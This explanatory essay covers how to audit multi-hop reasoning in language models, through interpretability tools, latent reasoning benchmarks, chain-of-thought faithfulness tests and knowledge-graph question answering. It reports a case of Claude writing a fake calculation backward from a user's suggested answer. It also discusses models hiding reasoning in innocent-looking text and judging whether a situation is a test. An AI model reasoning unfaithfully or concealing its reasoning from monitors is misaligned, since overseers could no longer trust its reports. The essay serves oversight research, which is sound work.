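The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" takes two hops, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A language model can answer it immediately, in which case any step through Texas happens inside the network. It can also write a chain of thought, such as "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin", before it answers. Or it can write a program, which an interpreter runs against a knowledge base. Someone checking whether the answer depended on Texas has different evidence in each case, but can run the same experiment in all three by replacing Texas with California at the intermediate step and seeing whether the answer becomes Sacramento.

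### Finding "Texas" inside a network

Nobody can simply look up "Texas" in a network's activations, because most neurons take part in many unrelated functions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, get around this with a replacement model, a more readable copy of part of the network. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the AI company Anthropic:

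1. They trained a second network to imitate the layers that process information at each word. It has 30 million units called features, of which only a few are active at a time.
2. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. Some respond to Texas, others to capitals.
3. For one prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature pushed the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph. Whatever the features failed to reproduce goes into it as an unexplained error.
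4. They removed the minor features and grouped the rest by hand.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features. Another runs from "capital" to a group of features that make the model more likely to name a capital, and the two paths meet at "Austin".

The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, Claude produced words that were not capitals. They then replaced the Texas features in the Dallas prompt with California features from a prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento".

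The swap is much stronger evidence than the presence of Texas features alone. A network might represent Texas whenever it processes "Dallas" without using that representation to find the capital. The answer changed with the state, so the Texas features must have influenced it.

But the graph also has direct links from Dallas to Austin. The two names often appear together in text, so the model has probably learned to associate them. Both routes favour Austin, and the swap shows only that the route through Texas can determine the answer when the intervention is strong enough. The researchers chose the strength of the intervention, and some of their other swaps, with places that are not US states, needed a stronger one.

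Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are successes, and even their graphs capture only a small part of what the model does. The method also takes the network's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain why the model drew on one word in the prompt and not another. An experienced analyst needs about two hours per prompt.

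### Reading unspoken words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes the Jacobian lens, a method that needs less work by hand. For each layer, the lens estimates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's chance of producing each word, now or later in the text, averaged over a thousand prompts. Applied to a particular activation, it gives a ranked list of words that the model is disposed to say.

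For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the unstated entity with a random one of the same kind. The answer matching the replacement became the most probable in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

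The spider direction may already contain a little of "eight", in which case the swap would change the answer directly and would not be evidence of an intermediate step. To test this, the researchers compared it with a swap of the answers themselves. The entity swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model uses the entity before it has the answer.

The failures are harder to interpret. In some, the model may have gone straight from the question to the answer. In others, the lens may have missed the entity, since it covers only concepts that the model writes as a single token. So an auditor who tries a swap and sees no change can't conclude that there was no hidden step.

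### The order in which entities appear

If a network took its hops in sequence, each bridge entity should appear in an earlier layer than the entities that depend on it. Some computations seem to follow this order. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens ranked 21 first, then 42 several layers later, and 49 only near the end.

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a less orderly pattern in questions about facts. They copied the internal state at one word and layer into a blank position in another prompt and let the model continue. If it produced "Texas", that state contained information about Texas. For questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the table gives the average first layer, out of 32, at which they could read each entity.

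| Hops | First bridge entity, read at the question's subject | Final answer, read at the question's last word |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On two-hop questions, the bridge entity appears well before the answer, as the Dallas example suggests. On four-hop questions, the answer appears before even the first bridge entity. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that early layers recall many loosely related facts and later layers select an answer from them. They compare the early signal to an intuition and report that it mattered more in weaker models and on longer questions. They also cite work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions correctly after researchers removed the models' knowledge of the first hop.

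An auditor therefore can't treat a list of the entities readable at each layer as a trace of the model's reasoning. If "Texas" can be read from layer 5, the information is present there, but only an intervention can show that the model used it. The order in which entities become readable also may not match the order of the model's reasoning steps.

### Knowing both facts is not enough

A program that can look up the state of Dallas and the capital of Texas can always combine the two lookups, but hidden reasoning is less dependable. Liu and colleagues found 1,029 two-hop questions for which Llama 3 8B answered every single-hop part correctly, but it answered only 609 (59%) of the full questions correctly. With three or four hops, the figure was 41%. *Omanic* (2026) reports a similar result for a range of models: when they got every separate part right, they answered about 60% of the full questions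 correctly without written steps.

A likely reason is that a standard network uses each layer once, from first to last, and may retrieve a given fact only in certain layers. If "Texas" emerges after the layers that hold the capital of Texas, the network can no longer use it to retrieve the capital. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites several studies in which the model retrieved the bridge entity correctly but its later layers often failed to use it.

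Looped networks, which pass information through the same layers more than once, should have less of this problem. *DiscoLoop* (2026) trained a two-loop network on invented facts, and the second pass combined them, as designed. The network learned its training questions perfectly but was much less reliable on questions unlike them, so having the bridge entity in time is not enough.

Written steps avoid the problem more simply. Once the model writes "Texas", the word becomes part of its input, and the network can use all its layers again to look up the capital.

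### How far models get without writing

Researchers at first had difficulty measuring reasoning separately from memory. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two hops separately, using prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They checked whether the phrase about the singer made the model recall Stevie Wonder internally, and whether stronger recall increased its use of stored information about his mother. They found considerably stronger evidence for the first hop than for the second.

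In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training data. This would rule out the Dallas question. On the remaining questions, the best models combined the facts 80% of the time when the bridge entity was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year, as in asking which country hosted the Olympics in the year an actress was born.

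Inventing the facts is the strictest way to exclude shortcuts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models on invented facts and asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Success in the mixed case is good evidence of hidden reasoning, because no training text could have linked the subject to the answer. The failure with two invented facts may reflect how models store facts from brief extra training more than what they can do with facts repeated many times in training.

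Scores on real facts have since risen quickly. Some questions avoid shortcuts by combining unrelated facts, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. He died at 86, so the answer is radon. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of such two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop ones without written steps. GPT-4, released in 2023, managed about 10% and 4%, and guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. Gemini's reasoning mode cannot be switched off, so there is a small chance that some of its answers involved reasoning hidden from the tester.

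Gemini scored 60% when the prompt also contained filler after the question, the numbers from 1 to 300, and 46% without it. The numbers contain no information about Tesla or radon, but they give the network more positions at which to compute. Text can therefore improve an answer without stating any of the reasoning behind it.

By autumn 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could handle longer chains. To answer one question, a model had to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right in all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was right 30% of the time. When the question described Belgrade as the last national capital down the Danube, Astra's score fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. These results come from a set of only 24 handwritten questions, so they illustrate what Astra can do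 but don't measure it precisely. Astra is reportedly a looped network, which may partly explain its performance.

Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measured hidden reasoning more broadly, with 14 models and 43 benchmarks in mathematics, coding and other fields. They prevented the models from writing any reasoning and estimated how long a person would need for the tasks that each model got right half the time. For GPT-5.5 this was about three minutes. The time for frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019, though the doubling period could be anywhere from about six months to almost two years. If the trend continues, models would reach 25 minutes by 2030.

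GPT-6 Astra may be there already. It scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks, which leaves too few hard tasks to determine its limit. Estimates depend on how it would do on longer tasks it hasn't been given, and a reasonable range is eight minutes to an hour.

Smaller models are still poor at this. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on up to a trillion tokens and gave them short prompts containing three people's birth years, followed by statements that three other people were each born in the same year as one of the first three. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, no model reliably beat the one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. The largest standard models reached about 50%, but most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text came first. The same models scored over 99% when the prompt gave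 the year directly. Even the simplest hidden hop seems to need the scale of larger models.

### What rising scores mean for people who read the steps

A chain of thought is most useful for oversight when the model can't do the task without it. If a task needs more steps than the model can take internally, the model has to write out at least some of them. A typical two-hop question nearly met that condition for GPT-4, but it doesn't for GPT-6 Astra, so the absence of "Texas" from the chain of thought no longer suggests that the model didn't use Texas.

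Models still have to write out steps on longer tasks, but they may write less for the same amount of reasoning. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that can take two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deeply in the same amount of text. The text might then go from Dallas to Austin to something that depends on Austin, with every line correct but half the steps missing.

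Ward and colleagues stress that they measured how much reasoning models could do unseen, not how much they actually do. Some models write out their steps even when they don't need to. The researchers consider their estimates a lower bound, because a model could learn to encode reasoning in innocent-looking text. They suggest that reasoning equivalent to three minutes of human work may be enough to decide whether a situation looks like a test, but probably not to plan anything long and complicated. The later figures for Astra make the second judgement harder to rely on.

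### Whether the written steps are the real ones

When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", an inspector can read the step without special tools. It is harder to tell whether the model used that step to reach its answer. The word "Texas" is now part of the input and can influence the answer, but so can the question, and the network may have computed the answer, Austin, before it wrote anything.

Researchers test this by changing the text. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. In the Dallas example, an experimenter could change "Texas" to "California" and let the model continue. If it answers "Sacramento", the answer depends on the written step. If it answers "Austin", the result is ambiguous, because the model may have ignored the step or corrected the mistake. Cutting the text off before "Texas" shows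 whether the model needs that sentence. Paraphrasing shows whether the wording has an effect beyond its meaning, as it would if "Dallas lies in the state of Texas" led to a different answer from "Dallas is in Texas".

Other experiments put a hint in the prompt and check whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. In one comparison, three reasoning models (QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1), which are trained to write long chains of thought, were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts. But *Lie to Me* notes that the test used only one multiple-choice benchmark and only hints that appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. Faithfulness also seems to vary with the task and the structure of the reasoning, so a good result on exam questions may not carry over to other work. Even when everything in a chain of thought is accurate, it can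 omit the factor that mattered most.

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to find a case where a model's written reasoning did not match its internal computation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote what looked like a normal calculation, with a value of 0.8 for the cosine. The graph showed that the 0.8 came from dividing the user's 4 by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for the division moved the answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the written calculation changed to match it. On an easier problem, the square root of 64, Claude got 8 whatever the user suggested.

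The experimenters built this case with a good idea of what they would find. It shows that a chain of thought can run in the opposite direction to the reasoning that produced it, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

There is also evidence that written steps can help a model reach its answer. The Jacobian lens researchers removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position in Sonnet 4.5, across a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-hop questions without written steps fell almost to zero. On school mathematics problems, the model's performance fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The most natural explanation, which the researchers also give, is that the text held intermediate results that the network would otherwise have had to store internally.

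### Having someone else carry out the explanation

Another proposal is to test an explanation by executing it. The model writes down its steps, and a separate verifier carries them out and compares the results with the model's. If the question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the verifier would look up the state, look up its capital, and check that the result is Austin.

This test catches explanations with wrong or missing steps, provided that the verifier follows them literally. Ordinary software would stop at a missing step, but a second language model may fill it in. If the explanation skips Texas, for example, the model may supply it from its own knowledge and pass the incomplete explanation.

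A pass shows that the steps are sufficient to reach the answer, but not that the model used them. Claude could get Austin from its direct association with Dallas, then write two correct sentences about Texas that would pass the verifier. In the cosine problem, if the user had suggested the right answer, Claude could have copied it and then written a correct calculation around it. Checking the text can't distinguish these cases from ones where the model used the steps, because the text is the same.

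The alternative is to make the executed steps produce the answer. The model translates the question into symbols, conventional software processes them, and its output is the answer. According to *Lie to Me*, this approach avoids the faithfulness problem for structured tasks but doesn't extend to open-ended reasoning, which can't be translated into symbols.

### Why an executed program fixes the answer

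With simplified relation names, a Neural Symbolic Machine could answer the Dallas question with this program:

```
(Hop R1 ContainingState)
(Hop R2 Capital)
Return
```

R1 holds Dallas, the first line saves Texas as R2, and the second line returns Austin. The inspector can see Texas saved in R2 and can see from the second line that the interpreter used it. If someone replaces Texas with California in R2 and reruns the second line, it returns Sacramento every time, provided the knowledge base has California's capital. The interpreter has no direct link from Dallas to Austin that it could use instead.

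The difference from a chain of thought is easy to write down. Let *x* be the question, *a* the answer, *z* a program and *K* the knowledge base. The probability of an answer is

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *x*) · [run(*z*, *K*) = *a*],

where the bracket is 1 if the program returns *a* and 0 if it doesn't. If *t* is a chain of thought instead, the probability is

P(*a* | *x*) = Σ_t P(*t* | *x*) · P(*a* | *x*, *t*).

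In both formulas, a neural network determines the first factor. In the second formula, it also determines the last factor, which still depends on the question *x*, so the network can ignore what it wrote and go straight from the question to the answer. In the first formula, the last factor depends only on the program and the knowledge base, so once these are fixed, the network's hidden reasoning can't affect the answer.

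### Hidden reasoning before the program

The argument covers what happens after the network has written the program. A language model that can go from Dallas to Texas internally can do so before it writes the first line, and the program may then contain the result. These three programs all return Austin:

| Program, in words | Source of "Texas" | Source of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Find the state containing Dallas, then its capital | Knowledge base | Knowledge base |
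| Find the capital of Texas | The model's weights | Knowledge base |
| Return Austin | Not in the program | The model's weights |

Each program determines its answer completely, and an auditor could rerun any of them. But the last is only an answer from memory written as a program. The original Neural Symbolic Machine couldn't write the second or third because it could start only from entities that the linker had found in the question. A language model that writes its own database queries can use any entity whose identifier it knows or can find.

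An auditor can look for hidden reasoning steps by checking that every entity and number in the program comes from the question or an earlier executed result. One that comes from neither is a sign that the model did part of the work internally. This check becomes more important as hidden reasoning improves, because a model that can get from the Danube to Nikola Tesla unaided could replace several lookups with a single name.

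The formula also doesn't explain how the network arrives at P(*z* | *x*). The network might choose a program because it expresses the question, or because it is likely to return an answer the network has already predicted, much as Claude worked back from the user's 4. A model that can see results and try again could keep querying until it gets the answer it predicted. KnowCoder-A1's search for the actress who plays London Tipton might be an example, because the trace doesn't show whether the model had already predicted her name when it dropped the show from its query. An auditor with a log of the failed queries could at least see that this might have happened.

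Attribution graphs could in principle help explain why the network chose a particular program. In a short program, the network makes a real choice at only a few tokens, such as the relation in each hop, so there is much less to explain than in a page of written reasoning. However, the method has a low success rate, and an auditor would have to repeat the work for each choice.

Finally, the argument holds only if the user receives exactly what the program returned. If a language model reads the result and writes the answer itself, as in KBQA-R1, the executed result becomes more text in *t*, and the formula for a chain of thought applies again.

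## When the displayed path did not produce the answer

Many systems that combine a language model with a knowledge base fetch facts, put them into the model's prompt as text, and have the model write the answer, without running a complete program. The user sees the answer next to a path of triples that appears to support it. Even if every triple on the path is in the graph, the model may have taken the answer from what it learned in training.

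### From paths to prompts

Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, describe a system with three stages:

1. A language model, fine-tuned for the task, reads the question and writes three plans. A plan is a sequence of relations with no entities in it.
2. Conventional software starts from the entity in the question, follows each plan through Freebase and collects every path that fits.
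3. The model reads the question and all the paths, then writes an answer and an explanation.

Stage 2 amounts to running a short program made of hops. If the system returned the results of that stage directly, the answer would depend only on the plans and the graph. Luo and colleagues had a good reason to have the model choose among the results instead. On WebQSP, only 47% of the results were correct on average, and precision rose to 75% when the model chose among them. But the model can give an answer that doesn't depend on the paths, just as it can give one that doesn't depend on its own chain of thought.

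Luo and colleagues include an example in which the model must have used something other than the displayed path to choose its answer. The question is which stadium is home to the team that won the 1946 World Series. The software finds two paths, and both go through the St. Louis Cardinals along the same two relations. One ends at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, where the team holds its spring training. The model correctly answers "Busch Stadium" and cites the first path as its reason, but the second path supports Roger Dean Stadium equally well. The model probably relied on training data to pick the Cardinals' home stadium, although the order of the paths in the prompt could also have influenced it. A program would have returned both stadiums, and the reader would have seen that the graph did not distinguish them.

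Luo and colleagues use "faithful" differently. For training, they count a plan as faithful if it connects the question's entity to the correct answer somewhere in the graph, so even a spurious path counts. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) defines "reliable" in the same way. Neither definition requires the model to use the path.

*Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) lets the model explore the graph with no extra training. At each hop, the software lists the relations attached to the current entities, and the model keeps three. The software then fetches the entities those relations lead to, and the model again keeps three. The model then judges whether the paths collected so far are enough to answer the question. If they are, it answers from them. If they are still not enough after three hops, it answers from what the paper calls its "inherent knowledge".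 One question can take up to 22 calls to the model. *Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) is a variant that adapts the breadth of the search to the question and can go back to correct a wrong path.

### Oscar winners and American directors

*Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) illustrates two faults in systems like Think-on-Graph with the question "Which American directors have worked with actors who won the Best ..." Answering it takes two hops, from the award to the actors and from the actors to the directors, and then a filter for nationality.

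The first hop returns 97 actors, and the model keeps three. It then has no way to reach a director who worked only with the other 94. If the model kept three winners at random, a director who had worked with one winner would stay reachable 3% of the time. For a director who had worked with ten of them, the chance would be

1 − (87 × 86 × 85)/(97 × 96 × 95) ≈ 28%.

The model has only the question and the actors' names to go on, so it probably favours actors who were prominent in its training data. It can't judge entries that have no readable name, and Adrien Brody, for example, may appear only as m.0f4vbz. The displayed path would therefore consist of real triples, but the model's memory would have helped determine which ones the user sees. *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph* also identifies early pruning of correct candidates as a weakness of current methods.

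The other fault concerns the word "American". These systems fetch the directors from the graph but usually rely on the model's memory to identify which of them are American. In the example, the model misclassifies Tom Hooper, who is British, as American and includes him. A reader who checked every triple on the path from the award through an actor to Hooper would find no mistake, because the path doesn't include his nationality.

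The model can also supply the last step of an answer from memory. Sun and colleagues describe a question about the majority party in the country that Canberra belongs to. The graph has no relation for a majority party. Think-on-Graph follows the graph from Canberra to Australia and then to its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, and the model supplies his party from memory. Sun and colleagues present this as an advantage over systems that only run queries, and for a user who wants an answer it often is. An auditor, however, would find no triple for the party, only the two that lead to Albanese.

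When the search fails, the displayed exploration may contribute nothing to the answer. Liu and colleagues asked which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" Nate Robinson had played for. Think-on-Graph made 32 calls to the model and Plan-on-Graph made 30. Both then stopped using the graph and answered from memory with "University of Washington", the same answer the model gave without the graph. The official answer was the university's football team. A log of 32 calls looks like thorough research, so it needs to show clearly that the system fell back on memory.

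### Running the constraint as a query

Liu and colleagues' system, CCoR, avoids both faults by searching over relations instead of entities. Given a chain of relations, the software looks up which relations could extend it. The model keeps the three most promising and saves the alternatives in case it has to backtrack. The actors remain a variable in a query, so the model never has to cut 97 of them down to three.

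After each extension, the model decides whether the chain is correct so far and whether it has reached the right kind of thing, in this case directors. If it has reached directors but part of the question remains, the model rewrites that part as a separate question, "Among all directors, who is from America?" It then identifies which entities on the chain the new question is about, and builds a second chain from them to a specific value, America. The software combines the two chains into one query. With Liu and colleagues' simplified relation names, it looks like this:

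```
SELECT DISTINCT ?director WHERE {
  BestActorOscar  award.winner    ?actor .
  ?actor          work.with       ?director .
  ?director       nationality.of  America .
}
```

The third condition does the same job as Filter in the Neural Symbolic Machine. If the graph records Hooper as British, the query excludes him regardless of the model's own prediction. The model can still choose a wrong relation, but the query now shows which one it chose. In the fight-song example, which took six calls to the model, the first chain found eight teams that Robinson had played for, and the second left only the football team.

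CCoR sometimes fails to build such a query. If it completes the first chain but not the second, the model uses its memory to filter the candidates. If the first chain fails too, the model answers without the graph. The system logs which of these happened, and this log is used to measure how much its answers depend on the graph.

### The Knowledge Grounded Rate

Liu and colleagues put every answer into one of three classes:

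| Class | Source of the answer | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Structured | Only operations run on the graph | 1 |
| Synthesis | Partial results from the graph, completed from the model's memory | 0.5 |
| Parametric | The model's memory alone | 0 |

The Knowledge Grounded Rate is the average weight over all questions, usually given as a percentage. If five answers out of ten are structured, three are synthesis and two are parametric, the rate is (5 + 1.5)/10, or 65%. The results with GPT-4.1-mini were:

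| Method | WebQSP: F1 | WebQSP: rate | Complex WebQuestions: F1 | Complex WebQuestions: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no graph | 47.7 | 0 | 32.1 | 0 |
| Chain of thought, no graph | 46.4 | 0 | 35.2 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 57.5 | 56.5 | 41.2 | 30.3 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 64.0 | 63.3 | 42.2 | 37.1 |
| CCoR | 78.0 | 90.4 | 57.8 | 69.1 |

The first two rows are enough to show that an answer's accuracy is poor evidence of its source. A small model with no graph reached an F1 of about 47 on WebQSP, and Think-on-Graph scored only ten points higher. If Think-on-Graph gets a WebQSP question right, there is a fair chance that the model could have answered it without looking anything up.

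A comparison of two models supports the same point. When the stronger GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-4.1-mini on 500 Complex WebQuestions questions with explicit constraints, the rate at which CCoR's answers came from the graph rose from 61.9 to 77.3, but its F1 rose only from 62.3 to 65.1.

The choice of 0.5 as the weight for synthesis makes the rate harder to interpret. A rate of 69.1 could mean that 69.1% of the answers were structured and the rest parametric, or that 38.2% were structured and the rest synthesis. Even so, at least 39% of Think-on-Graph's answers on Complex WebQuestions must have come from memory alone, because a rate of 30.3 means that at most 60.6% were structured or synthesis. If synthesis had a weight of 0, CCoR would still score higher than Plan-on-Graph, with at least 38.2% against at most 37.1%. If it had a weight of 1, Plan-on-Graph could overtake CCoR. Publishing the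 structured, synthesis and parametric percentages separately would remove this ambiguity.

The classification is a bigger problem. A language model writes all of Think-on-Graph's answers, so on a strict reading of the definition none should count as structured, and its rate should never exceed 50. Yet it scored 56.5 on WebQSP, so at least 13% of its answers there must have counted as structured. For Plan-on-Graph, the share must have been at least 27%. Liu and colleagues presumably gave full credit when the model judged the retrieved paths sufficient and answered from them. The stadium answer would then count as fully grounded, although the paths alone could not have determined it.

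The rate shows which stage of the system produced an answer. This is enough for CCoR's queries, because the software returns the result and the model cannot change it. When a model reads the paths and writes the answer, the rate still shows the stage but does not show how much the paths influenced the answer.

Liu and colleagues also report Faithful-F1, the rate multiplied by F1. Because it multiplies two averages, it cannot show whether the grounded answers were the correct ones. Suppose a system answers two questions, one from the graph and one from memory, and gets one right. Its rate and F1 are both 0.5, and its Faithful-F1 is 0.25, whichever answer was correct.

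### Changing a fact on the path

A stronger test is to change a fact on the path and see whether the answer changes with it. Altered data can expose a spurious program, and here the same kind of edit tests whether the system uses the data at all. For the question about directors, two edits would be informative:

| Edit to the graph | CCoR's query | A model that judges nationality from memory |
|---|---|---|
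| Record Tom Hooper as American | Adds Hooper | Leaves him out, if it knows he is British |
| Delete Steven Spielberg's nationality | Drops Spielberg | Keeps him |

Replacing a fact usually reveals more than deleting it. If Spielberg stays in the answer after the deletion, the system may have remembered his nationality or found it by another route through the graph. If Hooper appears in the answer only after someone records him as American, the edit is almost certainly the cause. The replacement should also be false. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which Think-on-Graph gave an outdated name for the Philadelphia Phillies' spring training stadium. They traced the mistake to one triple and suggest that correcting the triple would correct the answer. Being able to fix errors this way is useful, but a corrected answer would be weak evidence that the model follows the graph, because the model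 may also have learned the new name in training.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how often Think-on-Graph, Plan-on-Graph or Reasoning on Graphs follows a false fact placed on its path. Researchers have, however, removed or scrambled what these systems read. Luo and colleagues did this to measure how much each part of Reasoning on Graphs contributed:

| What the model read with the question | F1 on WebQSP | F1 on Complex WebQuestions |
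|---|---|---|
| Paths from its own plans | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No paths | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths | 35.2 | 37.6 |

The paths matter, since F1 falls by more than 20 points on both benchmarks without them. On WebQSP, random paths lowered the score more than removing the paths did, so irrelevant triples must have drawn the model away from correct answers it could have given from memory. Luo and colleagues describe this as a general result, but on Complex WebQuestions random paths were slightly better than none. Still, the model kept 70% of its WebQSP score without any paths. For any single correct answer, the model may have needed the displayed path or may have given the same answer without it, and we can't tell which from these averages.

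Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MissDiag*, removed facts more selectively. They used 1,050 questions from KGQAGen-10k, a benchmark by the researchers who found so many errors in WebQSP's official answers. Each question comes with a small graph of supporting facts. Wang and colleagues deleted up to 30% of these facts, either at random or starting with those closest to the answer, and always left at least one. All the systems in this table used the same model, Qwen2.5-7B:

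| System | F1 with all the facts | Points lost, random deletion | Points lost, deletion near the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads all the facts at once | 85.3 | 11.1 | 21.3 |
| Think-on-Graph | 79.5 | 7.0 | 11.4 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 79.9 | 6.8 | 11.6 |
| Generate-on-Graph | 81.7 | 12.1 | 19.8 |

Every system's score fell more when the deleted facts were close to the answer, which is good evidence that the systems use those facts. But Think-on-Graph still had an F1 of 68 without them. Some of those answers probably came through other paths. Among the models that read all the facts at once, deletion near the answer lowered scores by 26.7 points on average when the supporting graph was small, but by only 7.4 when it was large and had more alternative paths. The model may have recalled other answers from memory. Memory can't always replace the deleted facts, though, since Generate-on-Graph,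 which lets the model fill gaps in the graph with facts of its own, lost almost 20 points.

Wang and colleagues' data could help separate the two explanations. When they removed every fact that mentioned an entity, they also kept its name out of the prompt. If that entity was the answer and a language model still named it, the name almost certainly came from the model's weights. Scoring these questions separately would measure fairly directly how often memory replaces missing evidence.

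### Robust, or not listening to the graph

The same result can look like a strength or a fault, depending on what researchers want to know. *S-Path-RAG* (2026) simulates entity-linking errors by replacing 20% to 80% of the correct starting entities with similar wrong ones. Reasoning on Graphs kept about 80% of its F1, and the paper's own system kept 92%. The paper calls this robustness, which is a fair description if the aim is to answer correctly despite bad links.

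The same figures should worry an auditor. A program that starts from the wrong George Wilson will usually return the wrong occupation. If most starting entities are wrong and most answers are still right, either the wrong entities often lead to the right answers or the model gets its answers from somewhere other than the paths. The original question is still in the prompt, with the right name in it, so the model could answer from memory. The published averages do not show which is happening, but in the second case the user would see a path about one person beside an answer about another.

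Tests of individual answers are more useful to an auditor than averages. *KGRAG-Ex* (2025) removes entities, relations and whole triples from a retrieved path one at a time and records which removals change the output. *XGRAG* (2026) similarly changes parts of the graph, but scores each part's importance by the distance in meaning between the original answer and the answer after the change, rescaled so that parts can be compared. For the Cardinals question, such a test might show that removing the path to Busch Stadium leaves the answer unchanged. The explanation that cites this path would then be false, or at least incomplete.

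A fact can get a low score even if the model used it. When two paths support the same answer, removing either one may change nothing. An auditor can check for this by removing both together. A score can also be high only because the model words its answer differently each time, so the auditor should first run the unchanged prompt several times to see how much the answer varies.

Models sometimes fail to follow an altered fact even when told about it. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes a simple experiment on two-hop questions where one link in a graph changes. To answer correctly, a model has to accept the changed link and combine it with other facts it has learned. Some models answered as if nothing had changed. Others relied too heavily on the new premise and failed to use the stored facts they still needed. Both faults persisted across different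 prompts and after fine-tuning. *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph* also warns that models can depend too much on retrieved evidence, so always following the path isn't ideal either if the path is wrong.

Another way to find out how much a system relies on memory is to ask questions that memory can't help with. *MemoReason* (2026) does this for questions about documents by filling the same templates with real names and with invented ones, keeping the text's structure and the question's logic the same. Earlier studies often compared real and invented material that also differed in other ways, so a lower score on the invented material might only have meant that the questions were harder. Models still did worse on the invented versions when *MemoReason* controlled for these differences.

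A tester could apply the same approach to a knowledge base by renaming every person and place consistently in both the graph and the questions. An executed program would return the same entities under their new names. If a graph-prompted model's accuracy fell by 20 points, it had probably recognised most of the lost answers instead of working them out from the path, though unfamiliar names might also make the paths a little harder to read.

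## What an auditor can do with an executed program

When a system's answer is exactly its program's output, an auditor can find the cause of a wrong answer by checking the program one part at a time. The small knowledge base with New York City, Los Angeles and Chicago can illustrate this.

### An audit of one wrong answer

Someone asks "What is the largest city in the US?" and the system answers "Los Angeles". The log contains this program, in the notation of the Neural Symbolic Machine:

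```
(Hop R1 !country)
(ArgMax R2 population)
Return
```

R1 holds the US, and R2 holds everything whose country is the US. The auditor makes five checks:

| Check | Finding in this case | What a fault would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the program on the same copy of the data | Los Angeles again | A different answer, so the user saw something that this program did not return |
| Linked entity | R1 holds the US | R1 holds Mexico, and R2 is a list of Mexican cities |
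| Relations | "Country" in reverse, then "population" | "Area" in place of "population" |
| Constraints | Nothing restricts R2 to cities, but it contains only cities | R2 also contains California, which wins with 39 million people |
| Stored facts | New York City has a population of 0.88 million | This is the fault |

Whoever entered New York's population put the decimal point in the wrong place. To confirm that this caused the error, the auditor changes the figure to 8.8 million in a copy of the knowledge base and reruns the program, which now returns New York City.

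Confirmation is worthwhile even when the fault looks obvious, because there may be a second one. If the program had also ranked cities by area instead of population, correcting the population figure would not have changed the answer, since Los Angeles covers about 1,200 square kilometres of land and New York about 780. Either fault alone would produce "Los Angeles", so the auditor can't identify the cause from the answer. A missing population figure for New York would also produce it, because ArgMax skips cities that have none.

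Checking the constraints showed a second problem, which is that the program doesn't filter for cities. This has caused no errors so far, but the program will return California as soon as someone adds the state's country and population to the knowledge base.

An auditor can easily spot a wrong entity when it produces unexpected results. If the question is about the largest city in Georgia, the American state, and R2 contains Tbilisi and Batumi, the linker has picked the country. Two people with the same name, like the George Wilsons, are harder to tell apart.

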